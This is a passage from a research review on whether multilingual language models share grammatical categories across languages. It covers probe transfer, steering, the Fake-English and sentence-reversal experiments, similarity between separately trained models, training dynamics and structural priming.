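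The choice of test mattered most in a second experiment, on steering. Rahbar added the direction from one language's probe to the model's vectors while it processed sentences in another language. Rahbar then measured how much this changed the model's preference for the grammatical sentence, defined as the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences. For comparison, Rahbar also added random directions of the same size.

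| Relationship with typological distance | Correlation | p, shuffling pairs | p, shuffling languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer accuracy | −0.66 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Effect of steering | +0.08 | 0.18 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random directions | +0.24 | 0.0002 | 0.081 |
| Effect of steering minus effect of random directions | −0.22 | 0.0006 | 0.155 |

When languages are the units of analysis, the last row gives no evidence that steering works less well between more distant languages. It would be strong evidence if the language pairs were independent. Among the thirteen languages with working probes, the correlation is only −0.09 (p = 0.704).

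None of the 10,000 shuffles in the stricter Mantel test produced a correlation as strong as the one observed for transfer accuracy. The relationship between transfer and distance is therefore not an artefact of treating language pairs as independent, although unreliable probes may still explain part of it. The Mantel test may itself be too lenient, because it treats all languages as interchangeable even though some, such as Hindi and Urdu, are closely related.

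A result can also fit the known language pairs well but fail to generalise to new languages. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) uses 387 grammatical properties of 24 languages to predict how much training a model on text in one language helps it with another. The correlation between predicted and actual transfer was 0.705 when one language in a pair was new to the predictor, and about 0.41 when both were new. A predictor that used only non-grammatical facts, such as script, language family and the size of each language's Wikipedia, reached 0.62 with one new language, which was not reliably different from 0.705 in their test.

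A simple score for overall grammatical similarity barely predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.04. The properties may have helped mainly by identifying languages that transfer well or poorly to or from most others, which would also explain the drop when both languages were new.

### What steering and other interventions add

Steering did affect the model's predictions, so the missing trend can't be explained by a lack of any effect. Steering a language along its own probe's direction increased the model's preference for grammatical sentences by an average of 6.21 more than random directions did, and the difference was positive in sixteen of the seventeen languages. Directions from other languages had an average advantage of 2.85 over random ones, which multiplies the odds in favour of the grammatical sentence by about 17. This advantage was positive in 223 of the 272 pairs. Languages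 therefore seem to share something that affects the model's predictions, but there is no clear evidence that more distant languages share less of it.

The directions from all seventeen languages, including the four whose probes failed, beat random ones on average. The failed probes may have found something useful that their accuracy did not reflect, or random directions may be too weak a comparison. Rahbar points out that random directions match the probe directions in size but not in how they lie relative to the model's own vectors. Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter control.

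Boguraev and colleagues found that the effect of interventions declines as the distance between languages grows. They learned their directions only from examples the model handled correctly. Their regression also allowed for differences between languages, so a language that transfers badly to every other language cannot create the trend by itself.

Gidi and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and dropped languages with fewer than 50 usable prompts, which reduced their sample from 34 languages to 29. This filtering prevents the model's errors from looking like grammatical differences, but it can narrow the range of languages, as in Rahbar's experiment.

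### The same languages in different models

Comparing models avoids the problem of distance, because the distance between two languages is the same for every model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested probes for grammaticality in English, German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. Their English tests covered many kinds of error besides agreement.

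They used a very simple probe. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ is the average vector of the grammatical sentences and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ that of the ungrammatical ones, the probe's direction is

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$$

The probe subtracts the overall average from a sentence's vector **x**, then classifies the sentence as grammatical if $\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is positive. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points.

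They first checked that probes worked within each of the other five languages, the step that exposed the failures in Rahbar's experiment. In the five models they tested, successful probes averaged 61.4 percent accuracy in these languages and 66.6 percent in English. They then applied English probes to the other languages. In two Llama models, the share of successful probes was only slightly lower than for probes trained on the same language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, it dropped sharply.

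Grammatical similarity cannot explain this difference, because the languages and test sentences were the same. Transfer must also depend on how each model arranges its vectors. Li and Kim point to the Llama models' multilingual training text, but Qwen3's training text was also multilingual. The amount of text in each language or other details of training may matter more than whether a model is multilingual.

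## How shared categories arise when models train on plain text

The Llama models and Qwen3 differ in training text, vocabulary and much else, so comparing them cannot show why English probes transfer better in one than in the other. To find the causes, researchers have trained their own models, usually on two languages, and changed one condition at a time.

Researchers have considered four main causes of shared categories. Word pieces that occur in two languages start with the same vector, which might lead the model to align the rest of the two vocabularies. A model also uses the same weights for every language, which might push it to process similar sentences the same way. The languages may be similar enough that any model would arrange their words alike. Finally, the training text may contain stray translations, which a model can predict more easily if it matches words across languages.

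### Languages without a character in common

Early explanations of mBERT's transfer between languages relied mainly on shared word pieces. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this using Fake-English, an artificial language made by shifting the code number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English keeps the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but has no characters in common with any other language.

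They trained BERT models on Spanish, Russian or Hindi together with either English or Fake-English. They then trained each model further on a labelled task in its version of English and tested it in the other language. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Test language | Accuracy with English | Accuracy with Fake-English |
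|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Removing all overlap cost at most 1.4 points. However, this task does not test grammatical categories directly. At about the same time, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment that included a parser for UD trees. They trained eight-layer encoder models on English and one other language, and kept the vocabularies apart by adding a language prefix to every word. After training the parser on English trees, they measured the percentage of words in the other language for which it found both the right head and the right relation:

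| What the two languages share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.2 | 56.6 | 28.8 |
| All layers, but no word pieces | 72.3 | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| All but layers 1–3 | 69.7 | 54.1 | 26.4 |
| All but layers 1–6 | 61.7 | 31.6 | 12.0 |
| Only layers 7 and 8 | 50.9 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

The loss without shared word pieces averaged 0.9 points, far less than the difference between French and Chinese. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the main reason structural probes transfer in mBERT. Chi and colleagues could not rule out that explanation for some language pairs.

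Sharing words between languages can even lower accuracy. Dhar and Bisazza (2020), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on a large French corpus and a small Italian one, then tested number agreement in Italian. Accuracy was 74.8 percent when the languages shared identical words and 85.7 percent when language tags kept all words separate. A network trained only on the small Italian corpus scored 79.8 percent. But when they replaced the content words to make nonsense sentences, the network with tagged words scored 77.6 percent and the Italian-only network 79.4 percent, so French seems to have helped with meaning more than with grammar.

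### Shared weights and separately trained models

Parsing collapsed in Russian and Chinese when the languages shared only the top two layers. This does not establish that shared weights create shared categories, because the test itself requires some sharing. The parser takes the top layer as input, so it would fail on a separate network that represented subjects and objects in the same arrangement but along different directions.

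Wu and colleagues therefore also trained a separate BERT model for each language. They matched words in 10,000 translated sentences and used Procrustes analysis to find the rotation that best mapped one language's vectors onto another's, such as Chinese onto English. They then trained a parser on the English model's vectors and tested it on the rotated Chinese vectors. The parser transferred relatively well, and best in the middle layers. The separate models did worse than bilingual ones, except at parsing between English and French, and the gap was smaller for parsing than for recognising names. The translated sentences helped to find the rotation, but rotating the Chinese vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so the Chinese model must have learned an arrangement similar to the English model's without seeing any English.

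Zhou and colleagues extended this result to decoder models in 2026. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each row of *X* is one model's vector for a sentence, the same row of *Y* is the other model's vector for its translation, and both sets are centred on zero:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

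The score is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other. Over 36 pairs of languages, translated sentences averaged 0.78 in the last layer, compared with 0.17 when Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentence pairs. For individual words matched by translation, the averages were 0.38 and 0.03. The word scores, which are more relevant to word classes and grammatical relations, show a much looser match than the sentence scores.

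Similarity rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and was lower between languages that differ more in syntax (a rank correlation of −0.64). Even Amharic, on which methods based on mBERT do badly, scored 0.81 with English in the middle layer, compared with 0.41 for shuffled pairs. The Amharic model had its own vocabulary, so this result supports the view that mBERT does badly on Amharic largely because of its word pieces. Zhou and colleagues also inserted rotated vectors from an English model into a German one. In most cases, the German model then completed a factual sentence with the English model's answer. They did not test subjects or verbs this way, so the experiment shows that facts can be transferred between the two models, but not whether grammatical categories can.

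Shared weights do not guarantee shared categories. Dhar and Bisazza trained linear probes on French and applied them to Italian vectors from the same network. Word-class probes did much better than always guessing the most common label, though worse than probes trained on Italian. Probes for grammatical relations never beat that baseline, even in networks that read sentences in both directions. Training the network on more languages helped. In a network trained on nine, a French word-class probe was only 6.5 points less accurate on Italian than on French. These networks had an older design than mBERT and less training text, and the experiment cannot show which difference explains the weak transfer.

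### What kind of similarity matters

If separate models learn similar arrangements, the similarity must come from the text. K and colleagues tested which properties of the text are responsible. When they replaced the Spanish, Russian or Hindi text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy on the sentence task fell to between 34 and 36 percent, about chance. When they kept each sentence's words but shuffled them thoroughly in both languages, accuracy fell from 70.9 to 62.5 percent for Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1 percent for Hindi. Information about which words occur together is therefore enough for some transfer. Shuffling also makes each language harder to learn, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with transfer.

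Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, avoided this problem by reversing sentences instead of shuffling them. They trained a tiny BERT model, with vectors of only 64 numbers, on an easy-to-read English New Testament and an artificial copy with different word-piece numbers. Their score, from 0 to 1, averages how well the vectors match words and sentences with their counterparts in the copy:

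| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.70 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| Different halves of the text for English and the copy | 0.25 |
| Much larger model and separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Every sentence in the copy reversed | 0.01 |

Reversal leaves the grammatical relations intact. In *room the from cat the chase will dog the*, *dog* is still the subject of *chase*, and each word has the same neighbours. The model also predicted hidden words about as well as in the original setup. Identical relations are therefore not enough for a model to encode two languages alike. Dufter and Schütze suspect BERT's position vectors are the cause, because they mark a word as first or tenth in the sentence. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed copy, and the position of that last word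 depends on the sentence's length. They suggest that a model which encodes the distance between words instead might handle the reversed order better.

The effect was weaker with real languages. In a larger model trained on English, German and Hindi, reversing the German text lowered English-to-German transfer from 57 to 41 percent on the sentence task, still above the 33 percent expected from guessing. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models* (2022) also modified languages artificially and found that the order of constituents, such as verb and object, contributed very little to transfer. Composition, or how words combine into larger units, mattered most. The results may differ because moving whole constituents disturbs a sentence less than reversing the order of all its words. Real languages differ in constituent order, but none has the fully reversed word order of another.

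Dufter and Schütze also proposed that models share representations because they have too few weights to treat each language separately. Their larger model scored lower, which fits this idea, but it also had enough capacity to nearly memorise its small training text. K and colleagues, who used far more text, found almost the same accuracy in Russian with 133 million weights as with 283 million. Depth had a larger effect. When they held the number of weights roughly constant, the gap between Fake-English and Russian shrank from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24. A shortage of weights also cannot explain why separately trained models resemble each other, since each is trained on only one language.

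### Stray translations

In Dufter and Schütze's original setup, every sentence had an exact counterpart in the other language. Their score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when English and its copy came from different halves of the text, but the split also halved the text in each language and made the model worse at prediction.

Larger experiments suggest that translations matter less. Leino and Tiedemann (*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, 2026) varied the proportion of translated sentences in the training text and found almost no effect on how closely the languages aligned. Translations may have made alignment appear sooner, and they left fewer neurons specific to one language.

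Translation, however, does benefit from bilingual documents. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all of them lowered the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2. But in many of the failed translations, the model didn't write in the requested language. When asked for German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced it only 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the model trained with them. A model may therefore encode two languages similarly without having learned when to switch between them.

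Removing every stray translation from a multilingual corpus is hard. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) trained a model on nine languages without deliberately including translations, but still found small amounts in the text. Separately trained models provide better evidence, because a translation is useless to a model that never processes the other language. Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1 percent English in their main non-English corpora.

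### When transfer appears during training

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained the encoder model XLM-R and saved 39 copies of it, called checkpoints, over 1.5 million training steps. They trained linear probes for 44 languages on the last layer of each checkpoint. To measure transfer among 18 languages, they tested probes trained on one language in another, using translations of the same sentences.

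Within each language, the model learned grammar early. Probes for whether two words are linked reached 98 percent of their best accuracy by step 20,000 in every language, and word-class probes usually did so within one checkpoint of that. Transfer between languages took longer. The average pair of languages reached 98 percent of its best transfer at step 115,000 for links, 200,000 for word classes and 209,000 for the names of relations. The order varied a great deal between pairs, and only about 21 percent followed the expected sequence of links, word classes, relations and sentence meaning.

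Probes can detect a category in each of two languages long before a probe trained on one language works on the other. The exact times are less certain, because Blevins and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 50,000 steps after step 50,000. Information also moved between layers during training. By the end, probes on the best inner layer identified grammatical relations 7.6 points more accurately than probes on the last layer, on average over the languages studied.

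The results from separately trained models suggest that the delay may arise because categories become similarly arranged across languages early in training, but only later line up along the same directions. Researchers could test this by applying Xu and colleagues' measures of alignability to the same checkpoints.

### Structural priming

Researchers can use structural priming to test whether a model uses a shared category, without editing the model's vectors. Psychologists have found that people who have just heard a passive sentence are more likely to use one, sometimes even in another language. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in small decoder models.

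English and Dutch both have two ways to describe giving or showing. In *The cook shows a hat to the boxer*, the recipient follows a preposition (PO), while *The cook shows the boxer a hat* has two objects (DO). Arnett and colleagues gave the model a Dutch sentence of one type, the prime, and compared the probabilities of the two English versions of a target sentence. After a PO prime, the normalised probability of the PO target is

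$$P_N(T_{PO} \mid P_{PO}) = \frac{P(T_{PO} \mid P_{PO})}{P(T_{PO} \mid P_{PO}) + P(T_{DO} \mid P_{PO})}$$

where *T* stands for the target and *P* in the condition for the prime. The model shows priming if this value is higher than after a DO prime. For example, if the PO target is three times as probable as the DO target after a PO prime, and equally probable after a DO prime, the values are 0.75 and 0.5.

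Arnett and colleagues trained 16 models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Each model trained on one language for 64,000 steps, then on either a mixture of both languages or only the second one for another 64,000. The English–Dutch model trained on the mixture showed no priming before the second language was introduced, but showed stable priming from about 600 steps afterwards. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the Dutch corpus contained some English, which could have strengthened the effects on English targets.

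In the models trained on mixtures, every language primed English. English significantly primed Greek and one of the two Dutch constructions, but not Spanish. The Greek result cannot come from copying words or an auxiliary, because Greek and English share almost no word pieces, and Greek forms the passive with a verb ending where English uses *be* and a participle. Priming still does not prove that the model has a category "passive", since the model could be following the order of roles. Both passives can name the one affected before the one who acts.

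Models whose second half of training used only the second language became much worse at predicting the first. All the Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end of training, but priming with Greek did not last. A shared representation can therefore remain after a model loses much of its ability in one language, at least when the languages are similar.

### Changing when the second language starts

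Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, varied the timing more systematically. They trained small decoder models, each on one of 15 first languages, and added English alongside it from step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 out of 64,000. To reduce stray English, they removed sentences that mixed languages, about 48 million from the Indonesian data alone.

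They tested the bilingual models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and compared each with a model trained only on English. Positive transfer is the share of pairs that the English-only model got wrong and the bilingual model got right. Negative transfer is the reverse. Counting them separately matters because equal gains and losses would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

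The later English was introduced in training, the more closely negative transfer followed the syntactic distance between English and the first language. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.37 (not significant) to 0.74. Starting later also meant that the model received less English text. To isolate the effect of order, Issam and colleagues trained other models on the same unequal amounts of text but mixed the languages from the start. Both kinds of transfer fell, so the order itself had an effect.

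They also placed a translation of the grammatical sentence before each pair as a prime. Primes helped when the first language resembled English and hurt when it did not. Averaged over the 15 languages, a prime added 7 to 8 points of positive transfer. The negative transfer it added rose from about 8 points to 11 as English started later.

This benefit may come mostly from the translated words rather than from structural priming. A prime with the same grammatical construction but different words helped hardly more than an unrelated sentence. Scrambling the words of the translation left positive transfer about the same, though it greatly increased negative transfer. Rewriting seven languages in the Latin alphabet increased positive transfer, which suggests that shared word pieces help even though they are not required.

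To link these effects to specific neurons, Issam and colleagues selected the 5 percent in each component that responded most strongly to grammatical sentences. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3 points, compared with less than 1 point for random neurons. With primes, neurons in the attention layers mattered more. Removing them did more damage when the first language was close to English than when it was distant (a correlation of −0.73 when English started last). The other neurons they tested, in the part of each layer that processes positions separately, showed no such pattern.

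This is evidence that attention carries information from the prime to the English sentence. It doesn't show that both languages use the same neurons for the same category, because Issam and colleagues used English sentences to choose the neurons and measured the damage in English.

### What a model can recover from text

Shared word pieces and deliberately included translations help models form shared categories, but neither is necessary. Shared weights are not necessary for models to arrange words similarly, but without them a probe trained on English will not work on another model's vectors until someone finds the rotation that aligns the two models. Some similarity in how the languages combine words does seem necessary, since transfer disappeared when word frequencies were the only similarity left. No experiment has yet isolated which similarities are needed for shared categories such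 as subject or verb, because most of the controlled studies tested sentence meaning or translation.

None of these models received grammatical labels during training, but the people who wrote the training text followed rules of grammar. Those rules determine which words occur together and in what order. To predict words well, a model has to learn many of these patterns.

Researchers introduce the labels when they test the model. Wu and colleagues trained a parser on English UD trees and scored it against French trees in the same scheme. Its success means that the language model's training made UD's distinctions easy to extract in both languages, but not that the model arrived at UD's list of categories. Other lists may be just as easy to extract, since Kulmizev and colleagues' parsers did almost equally well with a rival scheme that chooses different heads. Even priming experiments depend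 on linguists to choose which constructions count as the same in two languages.

A stricter test would group the vectors without labels and then compare the groups with linguists' categories. The clusters that Chi and colleagues found in mBERT are a step towards this, although the links between words came from UD.
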